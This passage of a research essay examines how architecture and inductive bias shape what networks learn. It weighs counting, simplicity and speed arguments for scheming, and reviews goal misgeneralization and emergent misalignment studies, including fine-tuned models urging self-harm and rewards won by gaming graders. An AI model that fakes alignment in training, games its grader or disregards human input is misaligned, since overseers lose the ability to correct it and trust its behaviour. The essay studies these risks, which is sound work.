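These preferences can be strong enough to make a network less accurate. In one test, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks learned to use the complex features when the simple one was absent, but ignored them when it was present and scored about 95% on new examples. They fitted nearly all the training examples, including most of those the simple feature got wrong, so they must have memorized the exceptions.

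The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. Four convolutional networks with quite different designs, including GoogLeNet and ResNet50, relied entirely on the digit, even though GoogLeNet could classify the vehicle pictures on their own with 95.4% accuracy.

These results are compatible with those of McCoy and colleagues because the experiments tested different kinds of choices. In the main synthetic dataset, the simple feature separated the classes with one straight cut, while the complex features needed four. One cut is easier to learn for a network of almost any design. McCoy and colleagues' two rules for forming questions are simple in different ways, since one requires tracking word order and the other requires tracking clauses. Architectures differ in how easy they make these operations.

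The synthetic data also gave the architectures little chance to differ. The researchers usually applied a random rotation to the inputs, which mixed the features. Convolutional networks are designed to exploit patterns among neighboring inputs, but neighboring inputs in these data had no special relationship. The images did have such patterns, but all four networks tested on them were convolutional. The experiments show that very different networks can share a strong simplicity bias, but not that they would prefer the same features when the features differ less in simplicity.

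### Fitting a transformer to its task

An architecture that suits one task can be a poor choice for another. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far this is true of transformers. Some of them had earlier searched for better activation functions in small fully connected networks. This time they started from a transformer like GPT-2 and replaced its GELU activation functions, its softmax or both with trainable curves, each made of straight segments between about 120 points.

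The researchers first trained several models in parallel, with different random seeds but the same curves. They used most of the training data to adjust each model's weights and a held-out portion to adjust the shared curves. This reduced the risk that the curves would suit only one set of weights. They then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch in the usual way, so any improvement had to come from the new architecture.

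The new architecture brought large improvements on small algorithmic tasks. It learned four-digit addition and a nested arithmetic task two to three times faster than the standard transformer, even though the standard transformer was trained at its highest stable learning rate. On the nested arithmetic task, the standard transformer fitted the training data but made mistakes on new examples, and the new architecture largely fixed this. The new architecture also learned reliably on some tasks where the standard transformer's results varied widely between seeds. In some cases, it stayed accurate in narrower models where the standard transformer did not.

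The learned curves also affected generalization to longer inputs. A standard transformer trained to copy strings of up to ten tokens failed completely on longer ones. ALiBi, which penalizes attention to distant tokens, helped somewhat, and adding learned curves to ALiBi helped more but did not solve the problem. The researchers had used strings of up to 15 tokens to choose the curves, so the architecture contained some information about strings longer than those in the training data.

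These gains rarely transferred to other tasks. Curves learned for ordinary addition helped with addition with reversed digits, but most other combinations gave little benefit, and many did worse than the standard transformer. No architecture was best for all the algorithmic tasks, although the researchers did not try to optimize one for several tasks at once.

The results on language were almost the opposite. Teney and colleagues compared 12 model sizes on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. For ten sizes, the best learned curves changed next-token prediction accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, and for the other two they improved it by more than 2 points. The advantage was largest early in training and then shrank. Improvements on Java and Python code were also small, though relatively larger than on English. Curves learned on one dataset usually worked about as well on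 the others, including when transferred between English and code.

Most of the improvement on language came from replacing GELU. Models with a replacement for softmax barely matched the standard model or did worse, and when the search started from softmax, it stayed close to it. The standard transformer therefore seems close to a good design for language, at least among designs that differ only in these functions. Teney and colleagues call their experiments tiny compared with leading language models and say the differences may vanish with more data.

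They measured how well each language model predicted text of the kind it was trained on. They did not test which of two rules the models would learn from ambiguous data. The copying experiment is more relevant to alignment because it tested models on inputs unlike their training data, and the architecture made a clear difference in that test.

### Similar losses in larger models

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) gives the best evidence that architecture matters little in language models. It compares transformers such as Llama with Mamba, a state-space model that carries information forward in a compact state instead of using attention. For more than 6,000 saved models, the paper plots the loss on one dataset against the loss on another. Loss is the quantity that training minimizes, and here it measures how badly a model predicts the text or the correct answer. If architecture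 strongly affected how learning carries over between datasets, Llama and Mamba should have followed different curves.

Their curves almost coincided when the training data was the same. Changing the data moved the curves much further, while model size, context length and the tested optimizer settings had almost no effect. The table gives average losses on the test tasks for models with about 420 million weights, after about 8 billion tokens of training.

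| Training data | Llama | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile (mixed sources, copyrighted text removed) | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.78 | 4.75 |

Switching architecture changed the loss by at most 0.16, while switching from FineWeb-Edu to either of the other datasets changed it by at least 0.64. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that common architectures may have very similar inductive biases, but they leave open whether models with matching losses also behave alike.

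*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) concludes that architecture is an important consideration when scaling up, although Teney and colleagues cite it as evidence that architecture can matter less at larger scale. Tay and colleagues trained more than 100 models with ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion weights, and found that the best architecture changed with scale. Some models predicted text equally well but performed differently on other tasks.

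A standard transformer with 738 million weights and a Funnel Transformer with 2.9 billion had the same perplexity on web text, about 5. After further training on language-understanding tasks, the standard transformer scored 78.3 on the SuperGLUE benchmark and the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0. A Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence as it passes through the layers, so it may lose details that these tasks require. If so, the gap reflects a difference in ability rather than a preference for another rule.

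Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested mainstream designs without further training, while Tay and colleagues included more unusual designs and trained them on the test tasks. Widely used architectures may turn text prediction into other abilities in much the same way, but a new one might not. Looped transformers may be an exception, since they did better on some reasoning tasks than ordinary models with equal perplexity.

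Even two models with identical perplexity could behave differently in ambiguous cases, because perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on which of two rules a model has learned. One model gives the correct token a probability of 99%, and the other gives it 1%. Their losses on that token differ by ln 99 ≈ 4.6, but their average losses differ by only 0.000046. The smallest difference between Llama and Mamba in the table above is more than 400 times as large. If the evaluation text contains no such tokens, which rule a model learned doesn't affect its average loss.

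Perplexity is a partial guide to which rule a model learns. Among the T5 models, Mueller and Linzen found that models that were better at predicting text tended to move the correct auxiliary more often (a rank correlation of 0.67), but there were many exceptions. For the small recurrent networks and transformers, scores on familiar inputs were an even worse guide, because they were often nearly perfect whichever rule the model had learned.

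These comparisons also don't show that architectures behave differently at the scale of today's leading models. Large training sets contain examples that rule out many of the mistakes small models make. With enough varied text, almost any capable architecture should learn to form questions correctly. More data helps less when the missing examples are hard to produce, such as cases where a model could deceive its overseers without being caught. In those cases, the architecture's bias may still influence what the model does.

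### Goals in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions, and those rewards can fit more than one goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end learned to run to the end. Throughout training, getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it.

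Such an experiment could test whether architecture affects the goal a network learns as well as the grammar it learns. Researchers would train agents with different architectures on the same levels, using many seeds for each, and count how many went for the coin. The agents would also need to play equally well, since an agent could miss the coin because it cannot make the jump rather than because it learned a different goal.

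The question-formation results suggest that testing agents in one game would not be enough. Recurrent networks that seemed to prefer sentence structure in one task lost this preference in the next, and agents that go for the coin in CoinRun might follow position in another game. In reinforcement learning, unlike training on a fixed dataset, an agent's actions also determine what it sees next, so two architectures that explore differently will learn from different experiences. If they ended up with different goals, researchers would have to train both on the same recorded experience to find out whether the architecture had changed how they generalized or only what they had seen.

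## Counting and simplicity arguments for scheming

Scheming is an extreme case of ambiguous training data, because a schemer and an honest model give the same answers throughout training. Evan Hubinger argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that inductive bias favors the schemer by default, though he admitted that researchers understand these biases poorly. Carlsmith examined the arguments for scheming in detail in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and found none of them highly forceful. Each of the three main arguments has a premise about inductive bias, labeled as such in the lists below.

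### The counting argument

Carlsmith states the argument roughly as follows, although premise 4 is only implicit in the phrase "other things equal":

1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model must want the coins, or something that nearly always coincides with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants staples have the same reason to perform well for now.
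3. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward.
4. (Inductive bias) Training is about equally likely to produce any of the models that earn high reward.
5. Training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Premise 2 holds only if scheming works, meaning that performing well now protects the model's goal from later training. A model that doesn't scheme can still be misaligned, for example if it pursues reward for its own sake.

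Carlsmith doubts premise 4. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may eat at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Training can also overcome a very large imbalance. Suppose scheming goals outnumber non-scheming goals by 2^100 to 1, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would cancel the imbalance, if the non-schemer performed well enough to be worth them. A very large training run may have more than a million steps.

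Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. In this version, a model could apparently become a schemer in many ways and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids all of them. Carlsmith calls this version unprincipled and informal. It replaces premise 4 with the claim that nobody knows what training favors.

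### The simplicity argument

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* when training would produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and this argument grew out of that question. For a long enough maze, a general search procedure has a shorter description than a list of all the turns, so a strong preference for short descriptions could favor the search procedure even if training used only one maze. They expected architecture to matter a great deal, because a lookup table that learns each output separately will never contain a search, while the shortest program for a task might.

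Hubinger's talk applies similar reasoning to goals:

1. Every sufficiently capable model needs about the same knowledge of the world and the same planning ability, so models differ in complexity mainly through their goals.
2. An honest model has to store the intended goal or a reliable way of identifying it. This takes more bits the more complex the goal is.
3. A schemer can store the simplest long-term goal there is and work out what its developers want while it runs.
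4. (Inductive bias) Among models that perform equally well, training favors the one with the shorter description.
5. If the intended goal is complex enough, training therefore favors a schemer.

Carlsmith argues that the difference in premises 2 and 3 may be tiny. A schemer also has to understand what its developers want, so both models store that concept, and the honest model only needs a pointer to it. If a model has 2^50 concepts, a pointer needs at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

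Whether 50 bits is a lot depends on why simplicity matters. It might matter only because a simpler goal frees parameters that the model can use to earn more reward, and then 50 parameters are negligible. But if training also favors simpler goals even when they earn no more reward, and each extra bit halves a model's probability, then a model with a goal 50 bits simpler is about 10^15 times as likely. Carlsmith separates these two roles of simplicity and finds the first more convincing. Much of the disagreement about the simplicity argument may come from confusing the two.

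Premise 1 is also open to doubt. A schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may require extra parameters. If this reasoning requires more parameters than the simpler goal saves, the schemer is the more complex model.

### The speed argument

The third argument points the other way:

1. A schemer has to work out that performing well in training serves its long-term goal, and it has to keep checking whether it can safely stop pretending.
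2. A model that directly wants what training rewards can skip this reasoning.
3. (Inductive bias) Training favors models that reach the same result with less computation.
4. Training therefore favors non-schemers, unless the schemer's simpler goal outweighs the extra computation.

Carlsmith compares the extra reasoning that scheming requires with the parameters saved by having a simpler goal, using a network with 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to scheme takes ten steps, it uses 0.1% of the sequence. A concept such as honesty takes at most about a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%, by an estimate that Carlsmith considers conservative. Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning is probably larger than the advantage of the simpler goal, but that other details of training could easily outweigh both. The two percentages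 also measure different resources, and nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one step of computation.

The estimate assumes an ordinary feedforward network. Carlsmith says it is unclear how the estimate applies to models that are more recurrent, that do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or that remember their decision to scheme. If a looped version of the network ran its layers ten times, the same ten steps would use only 0.01% of the sequence. A model with memory might need to decide to scheme only once. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that storing intermediate results weakens the implicit penalty on long computations, and they listed weight sharing among the sources of simplicity bias. A looped transformer shares weights and often has more sequential depth. If the simplicity and speed arguments are right, both changes favor schemers.

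Hubinger doubts that a speed bias will prevent scheming, because developers who want capable models will avoid such a bias. In the talk, Hubinger cites an experiment with translation models in which the smallest models that fit the training data had the worst test loss. But that experiment varied the number of parameters, so it did not separate the effect of short computations from that of short descriptions. A looped transformer can compute for longer without adding parameters, because it reuses the same layers. Saunshi and colleagues found that a four-layer block predicted text better when it ran six times instead of once. This supports Hubinger's view that limiting computation makes models less capable.

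### Do counting arguments predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same reasoning predicts that training should produce networks that overfit, which is known to be false. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so more functions overfit than generalize.

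Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Only roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of the other problems right, yet the network generalized.

Networks generalize well even though they can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that rewarded a network for failing on held-out data. The researchers found many sets of weights with nearly perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Some were close to the weights found by ordinary training, which had a test accuracy of 98.5%.

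In the comments on the essay, Hubinger replied that a valid counting argument counts programs or settings of the weights, not functions. Suppose, for example, that a model consists of 100 bits. A general rule takes 20 of them, and the other 80 can have any value, so 2^80 settings implement the rule. Memorizing the training data takes 60 bits, which leaves 40 to determine what happens on other inputs, so 2^40 settings memorize. Although memorization allows far more functions, about a trillion times as many settings implement the rule.

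Later work by one of the critics supports this part of the reply. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the volume of weight space around a trained network within which its behavior changes little. Overfitted networks occupied smaller regions. Scherlis and Belrose's explanation is that the architecture gives simple functions more volume and that training is sensitive to volume, though they think real training probably does not sample in exact proportion to it.

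Steven Byrnes used a similar count in the comments to defend the argument for scheming. A specification containing "the goal is helpfulness" fixes the goal, while one containing only "the goal is" can take its goal from whatever bits follow. In the 100-bit example, if the intended goal takes 20 bits and a schemer can fill those bits with anything, there are up to 2^20 times as many schemers. But if the schemer's extra reasoning takes 20 bits, the advantage disappears. Byrnes replies that a model capable of such reasoning is already a premise of arguments about powerful AI. Even so, a model that can reason about deception may need extra machinery to do so reliably at the right moments.

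Counting weights therefore answers the overfitting objection but does not show that schemers occupy more weight space. Belrose challenged Hubinger to do the count with the known random-weight prior of very wide networks. Hubinger agreed that this would be the right kind of count, but said it was hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. This prior also depends on the architecture, so researchers would have to repeat the count for each one.

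Direct measurement is for now far too imprecise to compare schemers with non-schemers. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability of drawing the trained language model Pythia 31M, or one that behaves almost identically, at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. Hubinger thinks non-schemers are at a disadvantage, but doesn't know by how many bits. He suggests that 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while 10,000 might require a fundamental change to training. Even 10,000 bits is less than a hundred-thousandth of the total for this small model. The estimate also covers all models that behave almost identically on ordinary data, which could include both schemers and honest models.

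### Uncertainty about the bias and claims about it

In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith distinguished arguments that start from uncertainty about the inductive bias, such as the hazy counting argument, from those that make a specific claim about it. The simplicity argument, for example, claims that training prefers simple goals and that schemers have them.

Carlsmith used another example about Bob to explain why the failure of the overfitting prediction does not by itself count against scheming. Bob went golfing last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. This shows that Bob has preferences, but it is little help in predicting which restaurant he will choose. The success of neural networks likewise shows that training is biased toward some solutions. This counts against scheming only if the bias that prevents overfitting also works against schemers. If that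 bias is toward simplicity, whether it works against schemers depends on whether schemers are simple.

Critics reply that ignorance cannot support even a rough probability. Turner (2024) says in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that the counting argument provides about zero evidence. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the center, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. Counting goals, functions, programs or weights can likewise give different answers.

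One commenter objected that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any reasonable space. The essay's author replied that few of the DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepted that a count gives some evidence, and that it should carry less weight the further it is from how training works.

The paradox has a partial solution for neural networks. Schemers occupy a definite share of any given architecture's weight space under the random-weight prior, even if nobody can calculate that share. But training may depart from the prior, as the experiments with Muon suggest.

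### An illustration with ten bits

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits and the simplest scheming goal takes 10, and that the probability of a goal with complexity K is proportional to 2^(−aK). The odds in favor of the simplest scheming goal over the intended goal are then 2^(10a) to 1. The last column of the table also accounts for how many goals there are, on the assumption that the number of scheming goals doubles with each extra bit, from one at 10 bits to about a million at 30 bits, while only one goal counts as intended.

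| Strength of the bias, a | Simplest scheming goal against the intended goal | All scheming goals against the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 to 1 | About 21,500 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 32 to 1 | About 112,000 to 1 |
| 0 | Even | About 2.1 million to 1 |

Weakening the simplicity bias removes the advantage of the simplest scheming goal but increases the advantage of scheming goals as a group. An architecture with a weaker bias would therefore undermine the simplicity argument without making scheming less likely overall. The last column depends heavily on the assumption that only one goal is acceptable. If the number of acceptable goals also doubled with each bit from 20 to 30, the odds would stay between about 1,000 and 2,000 to 1 for all three values of a.

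A new architecture could also change K, and with it which goal is simpler. That would reverse the scheming goal's ten-bit advantage, whereas lowering a only shrinks it. If the intended goal took 10 bits and the simplest scheming goal 20, the odds at a = 1 would be 1,024 to 1 in favor of the intended goal. Such reversals are easy to produce for bit strings, where re-encoding the input made parity less sensitive than copying a bit.

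Developers are unlikely to adopt an architecture whose value of a is close to 0, because it would generalize badly on ordinary tasks. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks are popular because their bias toward low complexity often suits the functions they have to learn. But developers are selecting for a bias that works on tasks with known answers, which may be little evidence of which goals that bias favors. No one has measured a for goals, and the bound on P(f) would not give the odds of one goal over another anyway, because it sets only an upper limit on each probability.

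### Can a goal be simple?

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". One is the length of a program that does what the network does, which depends on the programming language. Another is the number of parameters the network uses for the task. A third equates simplicity with high probability, which makes the claim that training favors simple models true by definition. Belrose and Pope similarly object that if simplicity is just another word for likelihood, we can't use our intuitions about which goals are simple to judge which goals are likely.

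The number of parameters that encode a goal is the measure that fits the argument best, because it refers to the actual network. But researchers would first have to find out which parameters those are, and there may be no clear boundary. Belrose and Pope argue that keeping goals separate from the machinery that pursues them is inefficient, so training will not normally produce a model with a replaceable goal. In their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns of behavior. Whether a goal is separate also depends on the system's design. Hubinger and colleagues discuss systems in which engineers build the search procedure themselves and training supplies only the objective. The goal of such a system would be separate by design, and its description length would be much easier to define.

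Fourier measures, sensitivity and Lempel-Ziv complexity apply to functions, so they can measure the complexity of a model's behavior but not, directly, that of its goal. A schemer that wants paperclips and one that wants staples can behave identically throughout training. In experiments on Boolean functions, by contrast, researchers can list every output and see exactly how two rules differ.

Work on Boolean functions shows that a function with a short description, such as "copy the first bit", can still occupy only a small share of weight space. Similarly, a goal that takes few words to state could be hard for a given architecture to represent. This work does not show whether scheming goals are easier or harder to represent than honest ones.

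There is also reason to doubt that a network's preference for simple explanations would extend to its goals. Carlsmith notes that this preference may help networks because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. But on most views of morality, no goal is "true" in the way a fact is.

### Optimistic arguments need the same test

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, partly because of two claims about inductive bias. The first is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. The second is that networks are biased toward low-frequency functions, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues.

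The claim about shallow networks depends on architecture. Looping a network's layers adds sequential depth, and a model that reasons in text can follow a long chain of reasoning even if it has few layers.

The low-frequency claim depends on the measure. Suppose a model behaves well unless 20 particular bits of its input are all 1. Its average sensitivity is only 2 × 20 / 2^20, or about 0.00004, compared with 1 for copying a single bit and 0 for a model that always behaves well. A preference for low average sensitivity therefore favors the model that always behaves well only very slightly, which makes it weak evidence against rare defection. A measure of the largest jump between neighboring inputs would penalize the defecting model heavily, because its behavior changes abruptly at that one combination, but networks may not minimize that quantity.

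Another hopeful argument is that networks will learn the intended goal because it is simpler than the alternatives. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a study of CoinRun in which moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make agents go for the coin, although countless stranger rules also fit those levels. The intended goal was apparently simpler for this network than the strange ones. But CoinRun agents cannot scheme, so the experiment did not compare the intended goal with a scheming one. Even the ranking of ordinary goals might change with the architecture. Hubinger's talk describes a network that always classifies objects by color rather than shape. In Teney and colleagues' experiments with images, changing one constant in the activation function affected whether networks relied on color or on the shape of a digit.

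Arguments about the order of learning raise the same problem. If a model learns to want the right thing before it understands that it is in training, it gains nothing by becoming a schemer later. Hubinger considers this order unlikely for complex goals, because models learn most of what they know about the world in pretraining, before developers refine the models' goals. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton starts from the same stages of training but reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that scheming depends on four basic properties, including goal-directed behavior.

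Architecture can affect the order in which a model acquires such properties, just as Fourier features can make a network learn high frequencies first. But the developers' choice to train on general text before rewarding particular behavior probably matters more. A new architecture with the same training stages would weaken this argument less than it would weaken the claim that networks learn low frequencies first.

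### Which arguments depend on the architecture

The simplicity and speed arguments both depend on facts about the particular architecture. Predicting a schemer from simplicity requires knowing which goal the architecture represents more simply and how strongly training favors the simpler one. Predicting an honest model from speed requires knowing how much spare sequential computation the architecture provides and whether it can store earlier decisions. Belrose and Pope's two claims about inductive bias and the strict counting argument also require this kind of evidence. The counting argument requires it because assigning equal probability to every function is wrong for any network that generalizes, and nobody has counted how many weight settings produce each kind of model.

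Changing the architecture leaves only the hazy counting argument unaffected, because that argument doesn't depend on any specific claim about inductive bias. It is a reason to take scheming seriously, but not to call it the default outcome. Older evidence about inductive bias also becomes less reliable under a new design, whether that evidence was reassuring or worrying. This weakens the case for a 0.1% probability of scheming more than the case for a modest one, because an estimate that low requires confidence that training disfavors schemers.

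## Arguments about which values a trained model learns

A model can learn the wrong values without scheming. It may learn a rough version of what its developers wanted and act on it openly, both during training and afterwards. Predictions about which version it learns are also claims about inductive bias, but they are easier to test than claims about scheming because the model's behavior would not conceal its values.

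### Why a simpler set of values can win

Most alignment methods work through the training data: developers show a model examples of good answers, reward the answers that people prefer, or train it on a written set of principles. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that this can fail even when the data are right. Human values have many exceptions and fine distinctions. "Keep personal information private" is a short rule, but most people would make an exception for a doctor treating an unconscious patient. A model that learns only the short rule is right on nearly every training example and is simpler than one that also learns the exceptions.

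Here the learner may end up with the short rule even though the intended values fit the training data better. In experiments on ambiguous training data, by contrast, both rules fit perfectly.

The argument uses singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The theory measures the complexity of a solution by how flat the loss is around it. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and the loss near a solution rises as w². The loss is then below 0.0001 on an interval of width 0.02. If the loss rises as w⁴ instead, it is flatter near the solution, and the interval has width 0.2. In general, the volume of weights with a loss below a small ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. It is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. A simpler solution has a smaller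 λ, so more of the weight settings near it have low loss.

A Bayesian learner starts with some probability on every setting of the weights and shifts it towards the settings that fit the data. How probable a solution becomes therefore depends both on its fit and on the volume around it. For a simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one, the theory gives approximately

ln(P(simple) / P(aligned)) ≈ Δλ · ln n − d · n

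where n is the number of training examples, Δλ is how much larger λ is for the aligned solution, and d is how much lower its average loss is. The advantage in fit grows in proportion to n, but the advantage in simplicity grows only with ln n. The aligned solution therefore wins eventually, though perhaps not with the data available.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one example in 1,000 is an exception, that the simple rule has an extra loss of 1 on each exception, and that Δλ is 10. The simple rule stays more probable until the learner has seen about 117,000 examples, including 117 exceptions. If exceptions are ten times rarer, the switch comes at about 1.4 million examples, including about 142 exceptions. The number of exceptions therefore matters much more than the total amount of data.

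The architecture affects Δλ because it shapes the loss around each solution. A design that doubled Δλ to 20 would delay the switch in the first example from 117,000 to about 248,000 training examples, and a design that represents exceptions with less added complexity would bring it forward. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concentrate on data and do not estimate Δλ or d for any human value. They explain how the failure could happen but not how likely it is.

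Most results in singular learning theory also concern Bayesian learners, and gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which transformers learned to solve linear regression problems given in their input. The transformers first approached a solution with a low λ and later moved to one with a higher λ, much as a Bayesian learner would with more data. But the simple solution generalized while the complex one relied on memorization, so a preference for simplicity would have helped in this case.

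Pretraining may weaken the argument further. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about human values before its developers begin to shape its behavior. As Carlsmith noted about honest models, it may then only need a pointer to a concept it already has, which would make Δλ small. However, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that further training easily undoes safety training, which suggests that safety training makes only shallow changes.

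Pretraining data also contain patterns that developers do not want a model to act on, such as people making worse decisions than a sufficiently capable AI would. A model that learned this pattern could disregard human input without openly contradicting anyone.

### Emergent misalignment

A pretrained model may also learn bad values easily. In emergent misalignment, developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on one narrow kind of bad behavior, and it starts behaving badly in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model told users to electrocute themselves and called for humanity to be eradicated. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on incorrect advice in many fields, and by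 rewarding them for exploiting loopholes in harmless tasks.

Narrow training data of this kind fit more than one rule. A collection of risky financial advice fits both "give bad advice about money" and "give bad advice". A model has to check the topic of each question to follow the narrow rule but not the general one, even though the narrow rule seems like the smaller change because it leaves the rest of the model's behavior unchanged.

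*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions and found that models reach the general one much more easily, as measured by efficiency and stability. If stable solutions are those that survive small changes to the weights, this stability resembles the flatness that singular learning theory describes, and the general solution would be simpler in that sense.

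Zhang and colleagues tried to find a less harmful solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with five kinds of learning-rate schedule. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behavior on other questions. The largest such difference was small and shrank as they evaluated more answers, as one would expect from chance. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions with the same flaw. The search covered one model and one data set, and changing the schedule is a mild intervention, so a narrow solution could still exist.

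The broad effect is less robust than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it was very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few examples of good behavior seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this apparent improvement came from differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment.

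### Differences between model families

Domingues and colleagues compared eight open models using the same procedure. They fine-tuned each model once on each of 13 data sets and tested it on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test items from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no increase in misalignment.

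The score is the increase in bad behavior as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model misbehaves in 10% of its answers before fine-tuning and 28% afterwards, it scores (0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.2. The table gives averages over the 13 data sets. The number followed by B in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Capability is the average change on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

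| Model | All behaviors | Deception | Dangerous content | Capability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 |
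| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

Size explains little of this variation. The two Gemma 3 models have almost the same score although one is three times as large, and the two Qwen3 models differ by only 0.04. Scores differ much more between families and between generations. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability rather than changed values, since its capability also fell the most. Each combination of model and data set had only one training run, so the small differences may not be reliable.

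These families differ in architecture, pretraining data, and the methods their developers used to turn the pretrained networks into assistants. Most of the models are variants of the transformer, so the variation between them could come entirely from their training.

Qwen3.8-27B, which combines attention with state-space layers like those in Mamba, has the most unusual architecture of the eight models and shows almost no effect. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method, LoRA, may not reach enough of this network. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additions to selected parts of the model. They applied it to the multilayer perceptrons in all 64 layers, but to the part that moves information between tokens in only the 16 layers with full attention. The model's earlier training could also explain the result, since Gemma-4-31B, the other recent model, has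 the second-lowest score. Fine-tuning the state-space layers as well would show whether LoRA's limited reach was responsible.

Some direct evidence suggests that pretraining matters. Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness scores of misaligned models with those of the pretrained models they came from, question by question. The scores were modestly correlated, averaging about 0.3 on the two larger sets of questions. They could also predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after narrow fine-tuning from a model's internal response to a question before it. The fine-tuning data mattered too, because the same starting model went wrong on different questions when trained on different data. These comparisons used Qwen models, so they do not show whether another architecture with the same pretraining would go wrong on the same questions.

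Two models with the same overall misalignment rate may have learned different things. Domingues and colleagues also gave their fine-tuned models the eight questions that most earlier studies had used. Among pairs of models with identical rates on those questions, the largest gap on any single kind of behavior was typically 0.28. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. A comparison of architectures based on those questions alone could miss a difference in values.

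Emergent misalignment has appeared in several transformer families, in models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether it also occurs in substantially different architectures, because the one hybrid model in this comparison may have been harder to fine-tune.

### Strategies that earn reward everywhere

Reinforcement learning can also favor a general rule over narrow ones. A model can earn the same reward by learning a separate habit for each task or by working out what its grader scores highly and doing that, but only the second approach carries over to new tasks.

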